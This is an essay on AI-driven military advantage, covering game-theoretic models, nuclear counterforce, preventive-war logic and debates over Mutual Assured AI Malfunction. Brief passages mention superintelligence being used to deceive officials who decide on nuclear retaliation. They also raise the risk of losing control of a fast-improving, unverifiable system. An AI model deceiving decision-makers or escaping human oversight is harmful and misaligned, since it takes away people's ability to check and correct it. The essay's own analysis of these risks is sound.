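Once a state has deployed its AI, the size of its advantage depends on how the enemy responds. Lohn (2026), in *Rock, Paper, Scissors, ... Dynamite*, uses rock-paper-scissors to calculate the value of one extra option. One player can also throw Dynamite, which beats rock and paper but loses to scissors, while the other has only the usual three moves. If both play as well as possible, the player with Dynamite wins 55.6% of the time, counting a draw as half a win, compared with 50% in the ordinary game.

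The gain is small because the opponent, knowing about Dynamite, throws scissors in four rounds out of nine, up from three. The other player responds by throwing rock more often, and throws Dynamite only a third of the time. A new weapon can therefore be valuable even if its owner seldom uses it, because preparing for it makes the enemy more vulnerable to older weapons.

Dynamite is worth even less in a game with more moves. By Lohn's formula, if it fails to beat ten of the opponent's moves, its owner comes out ahead by about one round in 124. A Dynamite that beats fewer moves can also be worth more. In one of Lohn's seven-move games, one side's Dynamite beats three moves and the other side's beats only two, but the second side comes out slightly ahead because those two moves matter more. The same could happen in war if a follower with weaker AI used it only against the few systems that the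 leader most depended on.

If nothing can beat Dynamite, a player who has it alone wins every round, and if both players have it, every round is a draw. Much of the disagreement about superintelligence is about whether it would be unbeatable in this way or could be countered, as Dynamite is when scissors can beat it.

Lohn's players also know which moves exist, so the game leaves out surprise. An opponent who had never heard of Dynamite and chose evenly among the three ordinary moves would lose to it in two rounds out of three. A secret capability may therefore be most valuable the first time a state uses it.

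### How a small edge can decide a contest

Rock, paper, scissors has no measure of strength. To include it, economists who study conflict often use a contest success function. Gordon Tullock proposed the best-known version in 1980 to analyse lobbying:

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

Here p is the first side's chance of winning, x and y are the two sides' strengths, and m measures how strongly superior strength affects the result.

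| Strength ratio | m = 1 | m = 4 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1 | 55% | 67% | 86% |
| 2 to 1 | 67% | 94% | 99.9% |

A low m describes a fight in which luck, terrain and mistakes matter a lot. A high m describes one in which a slight edge lets one side destroy the other before it can reply, as when one fighter pilot sees the other first. If the winner gets the whole prize, a contest with a high m is winner-take-all even without a network effect. This is a better starting point than Schmidt's for arguing that a small lead could be decisive.

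But x and y stand for military strength, which depends on ships, fuel and soldiers as well as AI. If strength grows with the fourth root of AI capability, a 2-to-1 lead in AI gives only a 1.19-to-1 lead in strength, and at m = 4 the leader's chance of winning is 67% instead of 94%. The one-fourth exponent is only an illustration, and nobody has a reliable figure for it. It is probably higher for air combat between drones than for holding a city.

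World domination also requires winning more than once. A state that wins each contest 94% of the time has only about a 55% chance of winning ten in a row if the results are independent. In practice they wouldn't be, because an early victory may make the next one easier but may also frighten the remaining rivals into an alliance.

The formula also assumes that x and y are different, and AI could make them more alike. An older article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about military affairs, points out that the best human chess players became more evenly matched after computers surpassed them. In one later championship match, all 12 regular games ended in draws. The article predicts a similar effect in war because companies and universities, which spread their discoveries widely, are driving progress in AI. The comparison works only if both sides have similar machines. All top chess players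 can train with the same software, but a country with a secret model would try to keep its rivals from getting it.

### The price of winning

The contest success function gives the chance of victory but leaves out the damage the winner would suffer. A War on the Rocks discussion of the five theories of victory for a war with China rejects dominance against any nuclear-armed great power, because such a power could lose all its conventional forces and still annihilate the country that had defeated it. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* applies the same reasoning to the United States, concluding that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat because American nuclear deterrence keeps the country secure.

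In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive military advantage requires both a sudden leap in military capability and the defeat of the enemy's nuclear deterrent. If capability improved gradually, they say, other states could keep roughly level through their own projects, or interfere with the leader's before it was finished. If a nuclear power could still credibly threaten retaliation, even a much stronger state would hesitate to attack it. Katzke and Futerman think the United States might win an all-out war with China, but wouldn't risk losing a major city to do so.

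Both conditions are necessary. A sudden leap in drone warfare would leave the enemy's missile submarines intact, and a gradual improvement in finding submarines would give the enemy time to build quieter ones or put more missiles on trucks. Katzke and Futerman assume, without arguing for it, that superintelligence would meet both conditions. They take this assumption from people who favour a race, to show how dangerous a race would be if those people were right.

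The second condition is very demanding. Suppose a government values victory at 1 and the loss of a city at −20. With a 94% chance of winning, an attack is worthwhile only if the chance of losing a city is below 4.7%. The attacker must therefore be more than 95% sure that no weapon will get through. If it destroys each of the enemy's n weapons with probability s, and the results are independent, its chance of destroying all of them is sⁿ.

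| Chance of destroying each target | All of 6 submarines | All of 100 mobile launchers | All of 300 mobile launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 99% | 94% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |

Only one cell, six submarines at 99.9%, meets the 95% standard. China has about six submarines carrying long-range nuclear missiles, but it also has missiles on trucks and in silos, so an attacker would have to succeed against all three at once. The figures would be different if the results weren't independent, for example if one discovery revealed every submarine or one convincing type of decoy saved every launcher.

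### Hidden weapons and the people who control them

Submarines make noise, disturb the water and slightly distort the Earth's magnetic field. AI could reveal them by combining these faint signals from thousands of cheap underwater drones that would each miss the submarine on their own. Geography would also help an attacker against China, whose submarines have to pass through a few straits to reach the open Pacific. Even before today's AI, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate missiles were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy.

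However, better analysis can't recover a signal that never reached a sensor. Seawater blocks light and most radio waves within a short distance, and a quiet submarine can be fainter than the ocean's background noise. An attacker would therefore need to build and place very many sensors, and the defender could look for them. The defender could also change its submarines and where they operate. During the Cold War, the US Navy followed Soviet missile submarines undetected for long periods. After John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, revealed how well the Navy could hear Soviet submarines, the Soviet Union built quieter ones. It also kept many of its missile submarines close to home, where its own forces could protect them.

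Mobile launchers are easier to see than submarines but can move quickly and hide in tunnels. In the 1991 Gulf War, aircraft and special forces spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile missile launchers, and a later survey for the US Air Force could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Modern satellites and drones cover far more ground, and AI can examine every image as it arrives, so the 1991 failure is weak evidence of how a future search would go. But the defender can also put cheap decoy launchers on the roads, and the attacker would have to find and destroy each convincing decoy as well.

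An attacker could not easily rely on missile defence alone, because warheads travel at several kilometres a second and can carry decoys. In tests, the main American system for defending the country against long-range missiles has hit its targets only a little more than half the time. Missile defence is more threatening when combined with a first strike. If a strike had a 99.9% chance of destroying each of the 100 launchers in the table, and each launcher held one missile, there would be a 90% chance that nothing got through, which falls short of the attacker's standard. Adding a defence that stopped nine out of ten surviving missiles would raise that chance to 99%, which meets the standard.

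An attacker could instead try to stop the order to retaliate. Few people can give that order, and it travels over links that an attacker might cut or jam. This could be easier than finding every weapon, and cyberattacks might help. But governments have spent decades preparing for such an attack. Each British prime minister writes letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government. The Soviet Union built a system, often called "dead hand", to help ensure retaliation even if its leaders were dead. Rendall and colleagues warn that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind. A state can also plan to fire its missiles as soon as it detects an attack, so that the incoming warheads hit empty launchers. Such measures make retaliation more certain but also raise the risk of accidental nuclear war.

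Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon for the view that countermeasures could thwart all these methods, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. The defender has a much easier task than the attacker, because a single submarine that the attacker misses can do unacceptable damage. This advantage seems likely to protect any large nuclear state over several years. It is less certain to do so over a few months, because the defender might not know what the attacker had discovered.

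### Four years with the only atomic bomb

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years. The Lowy Institute calls their arrival a true revolution in military affairs, so the American monopoly is a good test of how far a country can use a temporary lead to coerce others. The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and Japan surrendered within days, although the Soviet Union had also just declared war on it.

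The Soviet Union gave up much less. In 1946 it rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international control. It withdrew its troops from northern Iran that year, but there is little evidence that the bomb was the reason. In 1948 it backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin. The United States responded by sending bombers to Britain, but it defeated the blockade by flying in food and coal for almost a year. The bomb may have helped to deter an invasion of Western Europe, if Stalin ever intended one, but it did not make the Soviet army leave Eastern Europe.

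The American arsenal was also much weaker than the word "monopoly" suggests. By the middle of 1947 the United States had about 13 bombs, and a trained team needed roughly two days to assemble one. In May 1949 a committee of American officers assessed a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. But it concluded that the attack alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe and the Middle East.

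In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. A month earlier, the CIA had considered mid-1953 the most likely date. The United States had overestimated its remaining lead by almost four years, partly because spies had given Soviet scientists the design of the American bomb.

One objection to using this case is that the United States never tried to dominate the world. President Truman was reluctant to use the bomb again, and the public wanted its soldiers home. A more ruthless government, or one with 1,000 bombs, might have achieved more. A leader with superintelligence might also be able to disarm a rival without killing millions of people, which would remove one reason for restraint.

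In another respect, though, the Americans had an easier task than any future leader in AI would. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons and no good way to attack American cities, yet four years of monopoly didn't give the United States control over it. China and Russia already have large nuclear arsenals, and recent leads in AI models have lasted only months. Unless AI progress speeds up enormously, this history suggests that a leader would gain some bargaining power and a stronger deterrent, but would fall far short of dominating its rivals.

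### When second best isn't enough

In cyber operations, a small difference in capability between two AI systems could have a much larger effect. Suppose some widely used software has 1,000 unknown flaws. Two countries use AI to search for them, and each patches its own computers against every flaw it finds. The leader's AI finds 950 flaws, including all 900 that the follower's AI finds. The leader then has 50 ways into the follower's computers, while the follower has no way into the leader's.

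If the two systems instead find flaws independently, the leader finds 95% of the 100 flaws the follower missed, which gives it 95 ways in. The follower finds 90% of the 50 the leader missed, which gives it 45. The leader still has about twice as many, but one good way in can be enough to shut down a power station, so both countries are vulnerable. Whether the second-best AI is useless therefore depends on how much its discoveries overlap with the stronger one's. Published benchmarks usually compare how many flaws models find, which doesn't show whether they find the same ones.

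The follower will find many of the remaining flaws a few months later, when its AI reaches the leader's present level. By then the leader may have hidden software inside the follower's networks, where it could remain after the flaws are fixed. American agencies reported in 2024 that Chinese hackers had kept access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years. A brief lead in AI could therefore give a longer-lasting military advantage, though the follower's improved AI might also find the hidden software.

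In past wars, cyberattacks have caused disruption without deciding the outcome. An hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some that the Ukrainian military used. Ukraine switched to other connections and kept fighting. But human specialists prepared that attack, and an AI that could attack thousands of systems at once might leave no working alternatives. The RAND team therefore recommends cyber resilience, the ability to keep operating after an attack succeeds.

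An attack on nuclear forces would be harder than an attack on a power grid. Governments keep the most important systems off the internet, and some are very old. The US Air Force used floppy disks in part of its nuclear command network until 2019. An attacker also can't fully test its method without risking discovery, and a repair could stop it from working at any time. Cyber operations are the most plausible route to the subnuclear dominance that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, but they are a less reliable way to disarm a nuclear state, because the attacker would have to be almost certain that every system would fail.

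### The case that superintelligence breaks the limits

People who expect superintelligence could object that this reasoning relies on past wars and known weapons. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence's military advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". On this view, a superintelligence could do decades of human research in months, and its enemy would in effect be fighting with weapons from an earlier era.

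Aschenbrenner's example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had one of the world's largest armies, but the American-led coalition had much newer sensors, aircraft and precision weapons. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost only a few hundred soldiers in the whole conflict. If a 20-year technological gap can produce that result, a leader in AI could gain a similar advantage by using AI to make 20 years of progress while it was still ahead.

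How long that takes depends on the speed of progress. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think AI could well bring "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade". At ten times the normal speed, a four-month lead equals a little over three years of normal progress, which is shorter than the American nuclear monopoly lasted. For a four-month lead to equal a 20-year gap, military technology would have to advance at 60 times the normal speed. That would be the sudden leap in Katzke and Futerman's first condition, and a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might produce it.

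IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also argues that the size of the capability gap matters more than who reaches superintelligence first, so getting there a week before China wouldn't automatically make the United States supreme.

Superintelligence might also find methods that people haven't thought of. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) lists several old assumptions about scientific research that AI has overturned or may soon overturn. One is that trying 10,000 solutions to a difficult problem is almost always too expensive. A leader with enough computing power could assign 10,000 AI research teams to finding submarines and would need only one to succeed. The usual list of countermeasures is not a rebuttal to this argument, because it covers only known methods. Before 1938 nobody could have listed the defences against an atomic bomb, because nobody had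 discovered nuclear fission.

But turning an idea for a weapon into a working weapon takes time. Rendall and colleagues note that sceptics, including Fearon, point to the time needed for procurement, production and integration. Faster factories would help the leader, but it would have to use existing factories to build the first of them. Methods that rely only on software avoid this delay, so they are the most likely to work during a short lead. They include cyberattacks and perhaps deceiving the officials who decide whether to retaliate.

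The leader would also need to be confident in a plan that nobody had tried. It could secretly test some parts, such as by tracking every enemy submarine for several months, but it couldn't rehearse destroying them all within minutes while blocking every order to retaliate. An estimate that the plan had a 99% chance of success would come largely from the superintelligence itself. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would be decisive only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is also when people would be most likely to lose control of it. A government might then have to risk its cities on the advice of a system that it had owned for only a few months and couldn't independently check.

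## Belief in permanent victory and the incentive to strike first

A government that can't check its superintelligence's advice may never dare to act on that advice against a nuclear power. But its rival can't count on this caution, and has to decide what to do while it is still strong enough to act. Political scientists worked out the logic of this decision long before anyone applied it to AI.

### A promise that nobody can enforce

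War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should always be a settlement that both would prefer. If one state has an 80% chance of winning, it could take roughly 80% of the prize without a fight, and both would avoid the damage. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments might fight anyway. One is that each side knows more about its own strength and resolve than the other does, and has an incentive to bluff. The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal, but one will later have a reason to break it and no higher authority can enforce it.

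A rising state can promise not to use its future strength to demand more, but once it is stronger, its rival will have little choice but to give in to new demands. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while its chances are still good. In Fearon's account, it may do so even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later.

Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared Russia's growing military power. Russia could have promised to restrain itself in the Balkans, where its ambitions threatened Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Fearon thinks such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. He doesn't claim that this problem alone caused the First World War, since German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. The fear of decline made them more willing to risk a war if Russia didn't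 back down.

In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ is the rising state's chance of winning a war now, p₂ is its chance from the next period on, c is what a war costs the declining state, and δ is how much that state values each period compared with the one before. The two states are dividing a prize worth 1 per period. If δ is 0.9, c is 1 and p₁ is 50%, the declining state attacks once it expects p₂ to exceed about 57%, even if the rising state gives it the whole prize for the current period. This small shift is enough because it is permanent, and the rising state uses it to get better terms in every later settlement.

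The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. A rising state can try to appease its rival with small concessions in each period. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that this fails when power shifts by more in a single period than the two sides together save by not fighting, because the rising state can't concede enough now to make up for what it will take later. Powell found the same mechanism in preemptive war, where a state that holds off gives its enemy the chance to strike first. If AI transformed armies over 30 years, states would have plenty of time to bargain, but they might not if it took six months.

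### A worked example

Suppose a declining state holds half of a prize worth 1 per period, and values each later period at 0.9 times the one before. If nothing changes, peace is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9), or 5. A war now would leave the state with 0.45 per period on average, because it might lose and the fighting would destroy some of the prize. The war would also cause a one-off loss of 1. War is therefore worth 0.45/(1 − 0.9) − 1, or 3.5, which is less than peace, so the state has no reason to start one.

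Now let q be the state's belief that its rival will take everything from the next period on. If that loss is permanent, waiting is worth

5(1 − q) + 0.5q = 5 − 4.5q

War is the better choice for the state when the expected value of peace falls below 3.5, which happens when q, the probability it assigns to losing its half, exceeds 1/3. If the state expects to recover its half after a while, it has to be much surer of the loss before it should choose war.

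| How long the loss lasts | Value lost | War pays if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 periods | 1.22 | Never pays |
| 4 periods | 1.55 | 0.97 |
| 6 periods | 2.11 | 0.71 |
| 10 periods | 2.93 | 0.51 |
| 20 periods | 3.95 | 0.38 |
| For ever | 4.50 | 0.33 |

War is worth 1.5 less than an unchanged peace. A state that is certain to lose everything for three periods if it waits would lose only 1.22, so it should wait.

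A deal could prevent the war even if the declining state were certain of permanent loss. If the rival left it slightly more than a third of the prize in every later period, waiting would be worth more than 3.5, and the rival would keep nearly two-thirds without fighting. But a rival that can take everything will have no reason to leave a third, and the declining state knows this. The rival also can't solve the problem by giving up the whole prize for one period, because that is worth only 1.

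Powell also describes how the cost of permanent defence can motivate war even without a risk of loss. If the state had to spend 0.15 per period for ever to keep up with its rival, peace would be worth only 3.5. War would then be just as attractive, provided it ended the need for that spending.

### How market reasoning raises both numbers

Suppose an adviser puts the chance of total loss at 20% and expects the loss to last four periods. The expected loss is 0.31, far less than the loss of 1.5 from a war. Doubling the chance to 40% raises the expected loss to 0.62. Keeping the chance at 20% but making the loss permanent raises it to 0.9. Neither change alone justifies a war, but both together do, because they raise the expected loss to 1.8.

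An adviser who thinks of AI as a winner-take-all market is more likely to make both changes at once. If there can be only one winner, a state that is behind should expect to lose everything, which raises q. If nobody can ever switch away from the winner, the loss is permanent. Schmidt's data-centre scenario contains both assumptions, since the follower can neither catch up nor survive. If the model were a winner-take-most market, the follower would expect to keep a share, and if switching were easy, it could hope to recover.

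An adviser who used evidence from the real AI market would lower their estimates of both the chance of total loss and how long it would last. That would also be a mistake, because the chance depends on whether the leader can disarm a nuclear state, and the duration depends on whether the loser can rebuild its defences.

A government acts on its own estimate of q, even if the estimate is wrong. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, stresses this in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Even if a disarming first strike is technically unrealistic, fear that a rival is close to achieving one could lead to a preventive attack. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AI or to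 deny them to a rival. The newsletter Import AI summarizes the answer given in a later version of their paper as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI", and adds that teaching policymakers how powerful AI may become could therefore make an attack more likely.

### What the example leaves out

The example ignores nuclear escalation. Suppose war also brings a 10% chance of a nuclear exchange, in which the state would lose 20. War is then worth 1.5, and q must exceed 0.78 for war to be the better choice, even if the loss is permanent. If the chance of a nuclear exchange is 15% or more, war is never the better choice.

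Nuclear weapons also make it harder for a rival to take everything, which lowers q itself. Fearon, who set out the logic of preventive war in an article 30 years earlier, argues this in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon expects the same of any state that can still destroy a few of an attacker's cities, however rich AI makes the attacker. He concludes that the danger of a rival getting there first doesn't justify a preventive attack.

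The example also treats war as final, whereas an attack on data centres might only delay the rival. Suppose a strike lowers the attacker's payoff by 1, leaves it with its half of the prize and postpones a permanent loss by four periods. The delay is worth 1.55, so the strike is worthwhile if q exceeds 0.65. A strike that removed the threat for good would be worthwhile at any q above 0.22, or above 0.44 if it had a 50% chance of working. A limited attack that works can therefore be more tempting than a war. Katzke and Futerman worry about this case, in which a government convinces itself that a cyberattack or a conventional strike won't escalate.

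Finally, the state in the example knows when its rival will overtake it, but a real government may not know whether a foreign laboratory is three months or five years from superintelligence. It could wait for better information, but that might come too late. In the collection, Sarah Kreps considers this long period of ambiguity the main danger and thinks a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed is itself dangerous because it leads competitors to neglect safety and security.

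Governments have considered preventive attacks more often than they have carried them out. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell's proposal to attack the Soviet Union before it became a nuclear power, and American plans in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme. The United States attacked neither country. Both cases show that intelligent people can find the argument for striking first persuasive, and that a government can reject it and coexist with a nuclear-armed rival.

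### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes turning the temptation to attack into a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each state threatens to sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance, so nobody expects such a bid to succeed. Other states don't have to rely on a rising state's unenforceable promise to use superintelligence kindly if they can stop that state from building it.

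The threats escalate in steps. A state begins by spying on its rival's developers. It can then sabotage them secretly, for example by degrading a training run or making chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then physical attacks on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think that physical attacks will probably be unnecessary and that states already have the means to carry out these threats. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and an underground one could take three to five times as long to build.

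Hendrycks and colleagues recommend several ways to keep the sabotage limited. States would make clear in advance what would provoke each step, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. They would also agree not to fortify their data centres. The precedent is a 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will give states a reason to develop ways of verifying what others are building, and they don't intend it to last for decades.

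### Would the threats work?

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, wrote an early critique. Mazarr restates its main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. One is that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, adds that even a cyberattack would be dangerous, because the US government said in 2018 that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging one with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could decide to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

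Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that frontier AI is an easy target because it depends on enormous data centres, laboratories with lax security, and chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. The two sides disagree partly about how much an attacker must destroy. Ruining one training run requires far less destruction than disabling a country's AI industry, but causes a much shorter delay.

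Another RAND objection is that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a determined state, because it forces that state to spend money on protection and steers it away from the most dangerous methods. A state that refuses all inspections also reveals its intentions. These effects would slow a race but not necessarily prevent one.

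Critics also ask what would trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI advances in steps that are each too small to justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja's proposed trigger is a huge fleet of AI systems developing the next generation without human help. They add that vague threats can work too. No country has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, though the United States has never specified exactly what would make it retaliate.

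Their trigger would be hard to use. Even after METR's work inside Anthropic, informed people disagreed about whether observed progress had crossed the company's own threshold. A foreign intelligence service would have to make a similar judgement with less access and then decide whether to attack. David Abecassis, another critic, worries that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, which would leave time to respond.

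The most serious objection to MAIM is that mutual threats of sabotage would make war more likely. The RAND critics expect each side to watch the other with near-paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that peace in the Cold War rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM rests on a readiness to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference but think their critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They think states will be tempted to sabotage one another anyway, and that agreed rules would make this less dangerous.

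That reply is fair about the temptation, but it doesn't settle whether states should protect their data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against it. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure so that no attack could succeed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience. In the worked example, hardening makes a strike less likely to succeed, so the rival will attack only if it is more certain that it would otherwise lose. But a rival that sees the construction begin knows that it will soon be unable to stop the project, and has a reason to attack before the work is finished. Resilience is therefore safest if a state builds it long before anyone thinks superintelligence is close.

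Delaney later estimated the probability of each step in the argument in a review for IAPS. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect superintelligence in American hands to disempower it almost completely. He gives a 60% chance that China, if it expects this, will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one person's informed guesses, but they show that someone can think each step is more likely than not and still doubt the conclusion.

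### A fear that feeds itself

A government that believes in permanent victory will spend heavily to achieve it first and will hide much of what it is doing. Its rival notices the spending but can't see the purpose, and may conclude that the government is preparing to dominate it. The rival then spends and hides more, which seems to confirm what the first government feared. This can happen even if neither government wants to dominate the other. In the worked example, suppose q starts at 20% and each round of spending and secrecy adds five points. After three rounds q reaches 35%, and war is the better choice if the loss is permanent.

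Frelinger and Mueller warn of an all-out race that states enter because they expect the first to reach artificial general intelligence to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Public statements can then alarm the other side. Katzke and Futerman argue that Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" gives China and Russia good reason to worry about their security. Chinese officials see 1991 as the year the Soviet Communist Party lost power and its country broke up. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the winner-take-all story about such AI makes conflict more likely, possibly over Taiwan.

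Secrecy also has innocent causes. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment for an ordinary commercial reason, but a foreign government can't tell whether the redactions hide a trade secret or a weapon.

So far, the belief that victory would be permanent doesn't seem to have pushed China or the United States toward striking first. Earlier in 2026, Mazarr reported that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Chinese experts did not expect China to face a profound disadvantage soon. American officials and AI leaders assumed that they were ahead and could stay there. METR has since reported that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, and Chinese officials may have changed their minds.

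Katzke and Futerman think the two countries could escape the loop because they face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. If each could verify that the other had no superintelligence project, neither would need to race. Katzke and Futerman believe such a project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue the opposite, that civilian and military AI are often identical and that inspectors would need to see both commercial and military secrets. Recent events support Vaynman and Volpe's view, since the company that tells investors it plans to automate AI research also sells a chatbot.

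### When the fear is justified

An essay in Lawfare also objects to calling the competition a race, as Graylin and Kahl do. But changing the language can lower q only to the extent that q was too high. If AI research accelerates itself steeply, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in capability, which is the kind of sudden shift that Powell identified as a cause of war. A rival that expected this would not be mistaken, so calmer speeches would give it no reason to change its view. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states can't base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about automated research.

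Reassurances may not be believable. Fearon showed that the other side learns nothing from an announcement the speaker would make whatever its real intentions were. The United States could promise today never to exploit superintelligence without giving anything up, so it would make the promise whether or not it meant to keep it. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, but concedes that there is too little trust for promises to be enough.

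If the declining state's fear is justified, states could reduce it only by changing what the leader is able to do. The declining state can do some of this itself by making its nuclear forces harder to destroy. Fearon relays a suggestion that if AI makes submarines easy to find in the oceans, states could keep their missile submarines in large lakes such as Lake Superior and Lake Baikal.

The rising state could also give away part of its advantage. Fearon notes that European powers sometimes did this with territory, letting a rival make its own gains so that the rival had less reason to attack. AI should be easier to share than land, because the leader can copy a model and still keep it. But the follower would also need chips to run the model, and the United States has spent years trying to keep its best chips out of China.

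Delaney considers whether a state could build its promise into the AI. The United States could train its models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. This would commit the government because it couldn't simply change its mind later. He suspects that the United States would be reluctant to bind itself like this. China would also have to inspect the model closely enough to believe that the rule was there and would hold, and it might learn how to build the model from such a thorough inspection.
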